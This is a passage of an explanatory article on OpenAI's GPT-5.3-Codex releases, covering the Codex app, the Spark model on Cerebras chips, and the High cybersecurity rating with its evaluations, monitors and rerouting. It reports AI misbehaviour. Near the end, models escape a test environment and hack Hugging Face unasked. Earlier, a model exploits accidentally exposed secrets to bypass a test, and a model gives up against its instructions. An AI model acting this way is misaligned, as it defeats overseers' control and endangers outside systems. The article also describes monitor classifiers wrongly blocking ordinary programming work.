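If the agents all edited the same files, they would interfere with each other's work. The agent working on the clocks might run the site's tests while the refund code was half rewritten, see a failure, and start looking for a bug it had not caused. The app avoids this by giving each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, which also leaves the developer's own copy unchanged.

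The clock agent finishes first. The developer opens its thread and reads the diff, which shows the lines the agent has removed and added. The fix works for local customers but not for those booking from abroad, so the developer comments on the faulty line and the agent tries again. Meanwhile, the email agent tries to download a software package. By default, agents can search only saved copies of web pages and need permission to run a command that uses the network, so the app asks the developer. Users can avoid repeated requests by writing a rule that always allows a particular command.

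The refund agent's tests reveal a bug. It is a one-line mistake, so the developer fixes it by hand in an editor, then combines the three sets of changes.

Worktrees postpone conflicts but don't prevent them. If two of the agents had changed the same line of the confirmation email, the developer would still have to decide which version to keep. The agents also can't review each other's changes unless someone sets them up to.

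Review also limits how much time the app can save. If each job takes an agent 20 minutes and the developer 15 minutes to review, three jobs done one after another take 3 × 35 = 105 minutes. Running the agents in parallel cuts this to 20 + 3 × 15 = 65 minutes. With n jobs, the ratio is

35n ÷ (20 + 15n)

which never exceeds 35 ÷ 15, or about 2.3, however many agents are running. A developer who does other work while waiting for an agent gains less than this. Faster agents would not raise the output of someone who already spends the whole day reviewing, which fits Sottiaux's remark that checking the work had become the main bottleneck at OpenAI.

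A skill is a package of instructions, files and scripts for a particular kind of job, such as turning a design into a web page or putting a site online. The agent can choose a suitable skill itself, or the user can name one. OpenAI said its staff had built hundreds for their own use, including some for running evaluations and "babysitting training runs". People write reusable instructions for work they expect to hand over repeatedly, so the monitoring of training runs that Codex did to help build GPT-5.3-Codex was probably routine by then, rather than limited to a few striking cases picked for the announcement.

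The scheduled tasks are called automations. The tennis developer could have an agent look through new bug reports every morning and leave its findings in a queue for review. OpenAI used automations to sort bug reports, summarise failed tests and write daily briefings about its releases. At launch, automations ran only while the user's computer was on.

OpenAI demonstrated the app with a racing game that Codex had built using more than 7 million tokens and two skills, one for web games and one for making images. OpenAI said the game took "just one initial user prompt", but also that it had kept sending Codex further instructions, chosen at random from a list of ten. The agent kept working because of these instructions rather than by its own decision, though no person had to steer it. One of them told it to play the game, find what was missing compared with the original and add it.

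### Downloads and users

The app passed 500,000 downloads within days, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex and Frontier Orchestration Platform*, and soon reached a million. Download counts include people who open a program once and never use it again.

OpenAI said on February 2 that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. The weekly number must have been lower, unless nearly all of them came back every week. OpenAI also said that overall use had doubled since mid-December, but did not explain whether "use" meant people, sessions or tokens. The same number of developers could use twice as many tokens by giving their agents longer jobs.

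That doubling happened before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, so the model can't have caused it. Later growth is also hard to credit to the model. The day the app launched, OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts for a limited time and doubled the usage limits on its main paid plans. The Super Bowl advertisement ran within a week, and by early March Codex users were moving on to GPT-5.4.

### What the restriction cost outside testers

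A subscription is poorly suited to running a benchmark. METR first tries a model on a smaller set of tasks to find a harness that suits it, then makes six attempts at every task, around 1,000 runs in all. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. A tester who started this process the day the API opened would have finished between March 3 and March 10, around when GPT-5.4 came out.

METR published its own result for GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20, four days before the API opened. Aigazine, a small news site, says OpenAI had given METR access. So outside testing was possible during the restriction, but OpenAI could choose who did it. That control doesn't seem to have skewed the result in OpenAI's favor, since METR found no improvement over GPT-5.2.

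A few days after the two launches, Opus 4.6 took first place in an Artificial Analysis ranking that combines ten tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* noted that the firm had not finished testing GPT-5.3-Codex. Once it had, the OpenAI model scored 54 points and Opus 4.6 scored 53. Opus 4.6 had led mainly because its closest rival was missing from the ranking, though a one-point gap hardly matters to a programmer choosing between them.

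Vals AI gives the model's release date as February 24, the day the API opened. Until then, the model ran only inside Codex, so outsiders could not change the harness to find out how much OpenAI's Terminal-Bench score depended on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says some harnesses change the reasoning effort in ways a tester can't control.

That left people relying on OpenAI's figures, sometimes without realising it. When GitHub added the model to Copilot, it said that "early testing" had shown record scores on "benchmarks we use" for coding, agentic and real-world abilities, and a speed gain of up to 25%. OpenAI had used almost the same words and the same percentage four days earlier. GitHub may have run its own tests, but its statement reads like a rewording of OpenAI's announcement and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

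OpenAI gave testers more access to later models. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that it tried GPT-5.5 at five effort levels before the model's release. The API opened a day after the firm published its results. OpenAI also gave METR (2026) early API access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version with its guardrails removed. METR published its report on June 26, 13 days before the API opened to developers. METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

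## GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the Cerebras chip

On February 12, 2026, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI released Spark, a smaller and much faster version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) puts its speed at more than 1,000 tokens per second, enough to write a 300-line file in about three seconds. Spark ran on chips from Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a dinner plate. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* calls Spark OpenAI's first GPT model not to run on Nvidia hardware.

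Spark handled only text, so users couldn't show it screenshots. Its context window was 128,000 tokens, less than a third of what the full model later offered in the API. OpenAI released Spark as a research preview to subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, one of its more expensive plans, and to a few companies through the API. Spark's usage limit was separate from the normal Codex allowance, and users sometimes had to queue.

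OpenAI intended Spark for work that the user watches as it happens. A developer might ask it to move a button, look at the result and immediately ask for a different colour. By default, Spark made small edits and didn't run tests unless the user asked.

Willison (2026) had early access to Spark and confirmed in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* that it was significantly faster than OpenAI's other models. He also warned that, despite its name, Spark was not simply a faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Nine days after the launch, Sottiaux announced in a post that Willison (2026) quoted that Spark was now about 30% faster, producing over 1,200 tokens per second.

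### Why models usually write slowly

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A GPU keeps a large model's parameters, also called weights, in memory outside the processor and has to read them again to produce each new token. The processor can do the arithmetic faster than the weights arrive, so it sits idle much of the time.

This puts a rough ceiling on the speed that one user sees:

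tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. For Nvidia's B200, a widely used GPU, it is about 8,000 gigabytes. If a model must read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, a single B200 can generate at most 80 tokens per second for one conversation.

GPUs make up for this by serving many people at once. One read of the weights can produce the next token in 50 different conversations, so the chip's total output is high even though each user waits. This keeps the cost per token low, and OpenAI said GPUs were still the most cost-effective choice for broad use. Several GPUs can also split the weights, but then they must keep exchanging results.

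A model processes a prompt much faster per token than it writes a reply. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the model can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights.

### How the Cerebras chip avoids the wait

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes a single square chip, about 21.5 centimetres on each side, from a whole wafer. The current version, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), has 900,000 small processors, called cores, and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, an average of about 49 kilobytes per core. The model's weights are stored on the chip, so they travel only a short distance to the cores.

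In the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering, Cerebras compares the chip with the B200, which is two chips in one package. The B200's bandwidth in the table is calculated from a ratio of 2,625 to 1 that Renaissance Capital (2026) attributes to Cerebras.

| | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 package | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | 29 |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion | 19 |
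| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 2,625 |

The difference in bandwidth is far greater than the difference in size because it comes mainly from where the memory is. Users see a much smaller gain. In its January statement about the OpenAI deal, Cerebras (2026) claimed responses up to 15 times faster than on GPU systems. If reading the weights were the only limit, the 100-gigabyte model in the example could produce about 210,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. Once reading the weights takes almost no time, most of the remaining time is spent on arithmetic and passing results through the model's layers.

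However, 44 gigabytes is not much memory for a large model. If each parameter takes one byte, a wafer can hold at most 44 billion parameters, with no room left for the conversation, and a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 23 wafers. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's blog, explains that the company spreads a bigger model's layers across several wafers, and each token passes from one wafer to the next.

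OpenAI didn't disclose Spark's size or say that memory determined it. But a small model with a short context window needs fewer wafers, which made it a sensible first product while Cerebras was still adding capacity. OpenAI said it planned to put larger models on the hardware.

### How much sooner a task finishes

To compare Spark with the full model, OpenAI estimated the length of a task as the sum of four parts:

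task time = (output tokens ÷ generation speed) + (prompt tokens ÷ prompt-processing speed) + tool time + network overhead

Suppose an agent writes 3,000 tokens and spends 20 seconds running commands, and the other two parts are small enough to ignore. At 1,000 tokens per second, the task takes 3 + 20 = 23 seconds. At 67 tokens per second, it takes 45 + 20 = 65 seconds. The faster model writes 15 times as fast but finishes the task only 2.8 times as fast, because the commands take 20 seconds however fast the model writes.

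The benefit depends heavily on how long the tools take:

| Tool time | Total at 67 tokens per second | Total at 1,000 tokens per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 seconds | 3 seconds | 15 times |
| 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.2 times |
| 20 seconds | 65 seconds | 23 seconds | 2.8 times |
| 2 minutes | 165 seconds | 123 seconds | 1.3 times |

This helps explain why OpenAI had Spark skip the tests by default. On a project with a two-minute test suite, running the tests after every edit would remove most of the advantage of a fast model. The user gets edits quickly but has to decide when to run the tests.

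Cerebras later published a result that fits the formula. In August, OpenAI began previewing Ultrafast, a service that runs its much larger GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), it generates up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard rate. Er reports that the whole job finished 5.6 times faster on GDPval's office tasks. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *速度不敵智慧？* (2026), gives the two times as 7.7 minutes and 83 seconds. If generation ran 14 times faster and nothing else changed, it would have taken about 408 of the original 462 seconds, because 408 ÷ 14 + 54 ≈ 83. The other 54 seconds would make up nearly two thirds of the shorter time.

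The same limit applies to AI research. OpenAI said its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast could allow several rounds in one working day. That is plausible if the model's reading and writing take up most of the night. If the experiments are training runs, they count as tool time, and a faster agent doesn't shorten them.

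### Cutting the overhead

While training Spark, OpenAI found that the rest of its system was too slow for such a fast model. It rewrote parts of the software that runs its models, changed how sessions start, and introduced the WebSocket connection that the Codex harness now keeps open to OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI reported three reductions:

- 80% less overhead for each round trip between the user's computer and the server
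- 30% less overhead for each token
- 50% less time before the first token appears

These percentages apply to different delays, so they can't be added together. OpenAI did not say how long any of the delays originally were. If each round trip had half a second of overhead, a 50-step task would have lost 25 seconds to it before the change and 5 seconds afterwards. Saving 20 seconds would hardly matter in an hour-long run, but it could halve a short one.

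The overhead per token also matters more as models get faster. At 67 tokens per second, each token takes about 15 milliseconds, so an extra half millisecond is hard to notice. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token takes one millisecond, and the same delay would make it take 50% longer. OpenAI switched on the new connection for Spark first and said it would soon become the default for all its models. The connection may be the most lasting part of the release, because it also helps models that run on GPUs.

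### What Spark gave up in accuracy

The Decoder reported that Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 77.3% for the full model. The gap is about 17 of the 89 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. Spark also scored below the older GPT-5.2-Codex, but only by about five tasks.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how long a person needs to check the result. Suppose a user runs a model, checks its work and tries again until it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average time for each working result is

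(run time + checking time) ÷ success rate

Spark takes 23 seconds per run and the full model takes 65. If their Terminal-Bench scores are used as success rates, a user who needs one minute to check each attempt gets a working result in 142 seconds on average with Spark and 162 with the full model. If checking takes five minutes, Spark averages 553 seconds and the full model 472. The two are equal when checking takes about 107 seconds.

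This calculation is only a rough guide. Terminal-Bench tasks are harder than the small edits Spark was meant for, so both models would succeed more often at those edits. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, which hurts the less accurate model more. Still, a fast model is most useful when the user can see at a glance whether the result is right, as with the position of a button, and much less useful for a subtle bug in a payment system.

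Spark's lower capability made the safety decision easier. OpenAI treated the full model as High in cybersecurity and biology, but concluded from its standard pre-release tests that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching that level in either. The announcement did not include the scores. Spark received the same safety training as the main models, including training on cyberattacks.

### The agreement between OpenAI and Cerebras

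Spark was the first product of a deal that OpenAI and Cerebras had announced four weeks earlier, on January 14. OpenAI (2026) said it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity (a measure of the electricity the machines use) in stages through 2028. Cerebras would host the equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg's sources put it at more than $10 billion.

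Cerebras gave a much higher figure in April, when it filed to go public. Citing the filing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the deal was worth more than $20 billion and that OpenAI could add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, for a total of 2 gigawatts. The first 750 megawatts are a binding purchase, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. The companies also agreed to design future models and chips together.

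OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, and waives the interest if Cerebras repays the loan in computing capacity. OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares on agreed terms, for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. At the May offer price of $185, those shares would have been worth about $6.2 billion, before subtracting what OpenAI must pay for them. OpenAI is therefore a major customer of Cerebras, one of its lenders and possibly a future shareholder. These ties give each company a financial reason to praise the other's technology.

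### Spark's retirement and the partnership since

In September, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would retire Spark the following week, seven months after its launch. He said use had kept falling and OpenAI now had clearly better models, according to *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. One developer quoted there called Spark fun but unusable. Another said even reading a project's logs quickly filled its context window. Some users missed Spark's separate allowance, which had let them keep working after their main one ran out.

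Newer services had also removed most of Spark's speed advantage. OpenAI ran the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, released at the end of September, on Nvidia GPUs. *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a speed of up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, eight times the standard rate. The last column below applies each speed to the earlier example of 3,000 tokens and 20 seconds of tool use.

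| Model | Chip | Top speed in tokens per second | Time for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | 1,200 | 22.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | 750 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | Nvidia | 300 | 30 seconds |

Spark wrote four times as fast as GPT-6.1 Sol, but on this task it would have saved the user less than eight seconds, and few people would accept a much weaker model to save so little time.

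OpenAI's choice of Nvidia alarmed Cerebras's investors, and the company's shares fell 20% in a week. Altman responded by calling Cerebras a close partner, 杨 reports in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴*. Analysts at Citi thought it was too early to conclude much from the decision, because they expected AI companies to launch new models on their own chips first and move them to outside providers such as Cerebras later.

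The contract gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep using Cerebras. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in November that Cerebras had $26 billion in outstanding orders, a significant part of them from OpenAI. Its adjusted third-quarter revenue from all customers was $230.9 million, about 1% of the value of the OpenAI deal, so Cerebras has probably yet to deliver most of the capacity. Cerebras had also signed Microsoft as a customer.

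On December 1, Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would combine their hardware, with Nvidia's GPUs processing the prompt and passing the stored results to Cerebras machines, which will generate the reply. Each chip will do the work that suits it, which speeds up two separate terms in OpenAI's formula. OpenAI had pointed out in February that a single job could use both kinds of chip. Cerebras's shares rose about 26% on the news, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), but were still roughly a third below their May offer price.

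## The High cybersecurity rating and its safeguards

Unlike Spark, the full GPT-5.3-Codex came with extra safeguards against hacking, because it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to deserve the rating, but applied it as a precaution after the model passed all three tests the company used as warning signs.

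### Why OpenAI didn't wait for proof

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to attacks at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) that matter in real attacks.

Proving that a model can do these things would require letting it attack well-defended organisations. OpenAI instead studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit flaws, pursuing a goal from the start of an attack to the end, and working consistently enough to scale up or escape notice. It then chose a test for each skill and set a threshold for each one.

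In OpenAI's view, a model that misses any of the three thresholds is not High, because it lacks a skill that serious attacks need. But a model that passes all three may still not be High, since the tests are easier than real attacks. OpenAI chose to apply safeguards despite this doubt. They inconvenience legitimate users needlessly if the model is less dangerous than feared, but if OpenAI had wrongly assumed the model was safe, it would have sold a tool for large-scale attacks with too little protection.

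Goldman quotes Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but he left out the doubt expressed in the system card.

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December, it expected its models to cross that threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's three tests

| Test | Skill | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
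|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Success within 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Average of 3 attempts | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range | Whole operations | At least one success in 16 attempts | 80% (12 of 15) | 53% (8 of 15) |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player proves a break-in by retrieving a piece of text, the flag, hidden inside a vulnerable system. OpenAI used public challenges that its in-house expert judged to need professional skill. The system card says GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex, but the launch announcement gives the new model 77.6% and the older one 67.4%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the system card's test allowed 12 attempts at each challenge, which hides differences in reliability. A model that solves a challenge in 20% of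 its attempts has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, and a model that solves it in 30% has a 99% chance. If the announcement reported single attempts, both statements could be right.

CVE-Bench uses real vulnerabilities in web applications. The model gets a general description of its task but isn't told the flaw or shown the application's source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble setting up the rest. With three attempts at each challenge, or 102 in total, the new model's lead of three percentage points amounts to about three more successful attempts.

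That small lead may have mattered a lot to the rating. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test of consistency. If the older model failed that test, the threshold must lie between 87% and 90%, and chance could have put the two models on opposite sides of it. But OpenAI did not publish its thresholds, and it may have been referring to the Cyber Range results instead.

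GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on Cyber Range, a test in which OpenAI builds small imitation networks and gives the model a goal, such as reaching protected information on another machine. The model has to plan the operation, find weaknesses and combine several of them. These networks are more realistic than capture-the-flag challenges, but they are less cluttered than a real company's network and have no defenders who might notice the intruder and step in.

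### How the scoring affects the Cyber Range result

A model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, then

chance of a pass = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time, since one success is enough. Even at 5%, it would pass more often than not. OpenAI reported only passes and failures, so the 12 passes could come from a model that nearly always succeeds in those scenarios or one that usually fails.

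Counting the best of 16 attempts is a sensible way to find the limit of a model's ability, and some attackers can try that many times. But a failed attempt against a guarded network may alert its defenders, and the attacker may not get another chance.

Cyber Range scores also depend on which scenarios are included. In December, as VentureBeat reported, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 81.8% (9 of 11 scenarios) and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 72.7% (8 of 11). For the February card, OpenAI added four scenarios that neither model solved, which lowered their scores to 60% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the new scenarios and, of the original 11, it solved 10, one more than November's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

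The fourth model in the comparison, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 47%, passing 7 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI reported no result for it on the four new scenarios and counted them as not passed. It passed 64% of the 11 scenarios with results.

Fifteen scenarios are also too few to rank similar models with confidence. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five that GPT-5.2-Codex didn't, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved one that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't. If two equally good models differed on six scenarios, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time.

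OpenAI's review of the transcripts makes the improvement more convincing. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them a key technical detail, which GPT-5.3-Codex worked out alone. Another scenario required sustained work over unreliable connections, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. The test itself had flaws in two scenarios, where OpenAI's logging system had accidentally exposed secrets that the model used to get around the intended problem. After OpenAI fixed this, the model solved one of the two as intended and failed the other, which tests whether it can avoid detection.

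### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, got much weaker results from GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to carry out an operation in several stages, stay within set constraints and recover when something goes wrong. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it often identified a plausible way in, but failed to keep its reasoning coherent from stage to stage or to change course when an early assumption proved wrong.

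Irregular also ran shorter tasks in three categories. The GPT-5.3-Codex scores come from Irregular's report, and the comparison scores from the system card.

| Category | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex trailed GPT-5.2 Thinking in two categories and tied it in the third. But Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and the two older models in its own harness, so the software around the models may explain some of the gap. In Codex, the model often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. Irregular concluded that all three models were "materially similar".

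These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole operations. They don't directly contradict the Cyber Range results, since the scenarios differ and OpenAI's may be easier, but they show how much the assessment of the model's ability depends on who writes the scenarios.

The other route to High is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. There is more evidence for this one, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI gave it early access, and CAISI's specialists used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and proprietary software, which they planned to report responsibly. CAISI observed that the model was still finding new results after at least 50 million unique tokens and tens of hours of analysis. That many tokens would fill the API version's 400,000-token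 window 125 times, so compaction must have preserved enough of the earlier work for the model to keep making progress.

These flaws were in real software, so finding them is better evidence of practical ability than finding a flag hidden in a puzzle. OpenAI's summary does not give the number of bugs, their severity or how much the specialists helped. These details matter because a model that finds only minor bugs under expert guidance would fall well short of High.

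Irregular thought the model would noticeably help moderately skilled attackers and would help experts on narrow tasks. The framework's two examples of High both require automating the work rather than just saving people time. On the published evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High or only just at it, which is the situation OpenAI designed its precaution for.

### How the safeguards worked

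The main difficulty is that attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the flaws, or may have copied someone else's code and want to exploit them.

OpenAI sorted requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests cover ordinary and educational security work. High-risk dual-use requests include advanced vulnerability research and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include making usable malware and stealing other people's data.

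As the first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, hold back the most sensitive details on high-risk ones, and refuse harmful actions. The model followed this policy more closely than GPT-5.2-Codex did, though slightly less closely than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The next safeguard was a two-stage monitor. A small, fast classifier first checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model read the prompts, tool calls and replies and assigned them to one of the groups. Running the slower model on unrelated requests, such as changing the colour of a button, would waste a lot of computing power.

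Depending on what the monitor found, OpenAI could send a request to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable at hacking, instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%. Irregular's results cast some doubt on whether GPT-5.2 is less capable, because GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category.

OpenAI also tracked risk by account. Repeated flags led to automated analysis and, in some serious cases, human review. OpenAI could then warn the user, restrict access to advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Software companies that used the API could attach an identifier to each of their customers, which let OpenAI act against one customer without cutting off the rest.

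Before launch, OpenAI's testers and the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards, but OpenAI judged that the combined layers reduced the risk enough.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as the model so that defenders could keep working. Anyone logged in started with access to the model's advanced security abilities, subject to monitoring, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep it. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

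Trusted users could test systems with the owner's permission, look for vulnerabilities and study malware. The usage policies still applied to them, and OpenAI could remove anyone who kept asking for harmful actions. Verifying users' identities discourages abuse but doesn't reveal what they intend, and OpenAI acknowledged that a bad actor might get through.

OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work, particularly on open-source software and critical infrastructure. It had already begun offering free security scans to widely used open-source projects such as Next.js, a website framework. A researcher had recently used Codex to find vulnerabilities in Next.js.

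### False alarms

OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as few dangerous requests as possible, which meant accepting many false alarms. On a set of difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky replies. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for replies, meaning that about 76 of every 100 replies it flagged were low-risk.

The share of wrong flags in everyday use could differ from the three in four found in this test, because OpenAI had filled the test set with borderline cases and examples that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Ordinary requests are easier to judge, but dangerous ones are also far rarer, which lowers precision. If one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, and a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, a million requests produce 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, for a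 precision of about 7%.

False alarms also make the monitor less useful for security. OpenAI noted that they lengthen the review queue, which can delay the discovery of someone dangerous.

Users began to notice the rerouting within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber described a session that suddenly became slower and felt different. A log from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The subscriber later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after identity verification. A bug may have caused some of these early cases, and one person's log can't show how common they were.

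At first, users could easily miss the switch to GPT-5.2. OpenAI planned to add notifications to all versions of Codex, according to a company statement quoted on its forum by a poster who accused it of locking people out with false alarms. Without a notification, someone disappointed by GPT-5.3-Codex's work might have been judging GPT-5.2 instead. On OpenAI's launch benchmarks, GPT-5.2 was nearly as good at ordinary code changes but scored 15 points lower on terminal work.

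By April, Codex displayed a notice, but the false alarms continued. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected reports of them from Codex's GitHub page. One user was tidying up a program's interface, and another was working on an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI's representatives thanked one of them and said the report would help tune the classifier. These reports show that ordinary programmers ran into the safeguards, but not how often, because OpenAI did not publish the share of requests it rerouted.

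### The biology rating

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in the biological and chemical category, as it had earlier GPT-5 series models, and applied the same safeguards. The model performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. It beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but scored below the median expert on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures.

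### Later models

OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards beyond Codex in its next major release, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability.

In April, OpenAI was also expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refused fewer legitimate security requests. A later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's tests and was still rated High, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

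On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first possible Critical model, saying that the company could not rule out that rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had made the same kind of judgment about GPT-5.3-Codex, one level lower. Some coverage overstated the announcement, including *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which said Astra had "hit" the Critical threshold. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI stated that Astra did meet it.

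The evidence for that rating was much more direct than any evidence from February. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

| Model | Date of rating | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High |
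| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | High |
| Astra | September 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | By November 2026 | Critical |

The last entry comes from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers.

A model below Critical had already caused a real breach. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had asked them to, but the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.3-Codex were mainly meant to stop misuse by customers. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the model's High rating also required protection against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented the breach. For Astra, it added monitoring that can stop the model if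 it appears to act without authorisation.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate users' long tasks and work unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but in the API the task stops.

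## The dispute over California's AI safety law

The High cybersecurity rating led to a legal complaint within days of the launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for protection against both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by a High model inside the company. On February 10, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the internal protections. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that took effect on January 1. OpenAI denied the accusation. Because SB 53 makes large AI companies follow their own safety policies, the argument is mostly about how to read one row of a table in the framework.

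### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to:

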